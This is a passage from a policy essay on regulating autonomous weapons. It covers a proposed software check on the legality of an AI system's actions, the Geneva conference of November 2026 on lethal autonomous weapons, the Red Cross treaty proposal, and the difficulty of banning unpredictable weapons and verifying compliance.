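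Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a different approach, in which software would check the legality of an AI system's actions as it operates. Each system would be registered to a person or organisation responsible for it. Legal terms written partly as code would define the system's authority, and a separate program would compare each action with those terms and the law in force at the time. People could revoke that authority. Most of the proposal concerns civilian AI agents, but it also covers autonomous weapons and would treat a mission plan as a set of these legal terms.

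On a combat aircraft, such a program could enforce the limits of legal authority during a mission. It could block an attack after permission had expired, outside the assigned area, or by an aircraft whose latest software had not passed its weapons review. The software check would be very useful in a fleet with frequent updates, though somebody would still have to carry out the reviews. The program would also depend on the recogniser's label to tell a launcher from a lorry, and a jammed aircraft might never receive the message revoking its authority.

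### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed for more than a decade whether autonomous weapons need their own treaty. The talks take place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Decisions require consensus, so one state can block a new protocol.

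On 21 November 2026, the convention's review conference agreed on a two-year process to "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to finish a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

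Khaama Press, drawing on Reuters, reports in *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that a plan to negotiate a binding protocol became, behind closed doors, a plan to negotiate "an instrument". Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by 3:30 a.m. Løvold openly favours a treaty, but his account of the result agrees with the others.

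In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes a treaty that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly. Other autonomous weapons would remain lawful, with limits on their targets, area, duration, situations and scale of use. In HeadTopics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, gives warship missile defences as an example of relatively limited risk because they fire at recognisable missiles on the open sea. He is more worried about weapons that search for targets, such as loitering munitions that hunt radars.

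The ban on unpredictable weapons would matter most for aircraft that learn. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes these as weapons whose operators can't predict the outcome of using force, because of either the design or what happens during use. A target-recognition system that learned new targets in flight would very likely count as one. A jet that relearned how to turn after losing part of its tail might not, if a person still chose its target and the missile still behaved as expected.

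Frozen software is harder to classify. The Air Force's missile recogniser may have been predictable from the angle it was trained on, but it clearly wasn't from overhead. A ban that applied only to the design would miss that failure, while one that covered any surprise during use could apply to almost every weapon. The most workable ban would probably prohibit using a weapon outside the conditions in which testers had shown it to be predictable. Commanders would then need to know those conditions and recognise when they no longer held.

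Supporters of a treaty argue that autonomous weapons reduce users' control over who is struck, that these weapons will spread to armed groups, and that machines shouldn't make life-and-death decisions. The Red Cross adds that clear rules would spare developers costly redesigns. It cites the convention's ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted before armies used such weapons widely. The precedent is encouraging but not very close. Armies could do without blinding lasers, but several are spending heavily on autonomous aircraft, and the Red Cross says autonomous weapons are already in use.

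The opponents' position is less well documented. According to Løvold, the United States and Russia weakened the text until the instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". This suggests that they think existing law is largely sufficient. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. But existing law relies heavily on each state to review its own weapons, and few states are known to do so. Anyone who thinks current law is enough therefore has a strong reason to want those reviews to be more common and more open.

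The military argument against new limits is that an enemy may not follow them. CSIS says that Russia is already fielding autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from each engagement, and that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". This is a serious argument for developing and testing the technology, which the Red Cross's proposal would largely allow. It is a weaker argument for unpredictable weapons, because commanders also have reason to avoid an aircraft that might attack its own side.

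Verification may be the most difficult problem. An inspector can count missiles, but the same jet could need a pilot's approval to attack one day and attack by itself the next, after a software update. States could keep tamper-resistant records of each attack and the software version used, but they would be reluctant to show these to a rival.

Løvold thinks that states that want binding rules should now pursue them outside the convention, where Russia and the United States would have no veto. Supporters could finish such a treaty sooner, and it might influence manufacturers and allies. But it would not bind states that refused to join, which would probably include some of the main developers of autonomous combat aircraft.
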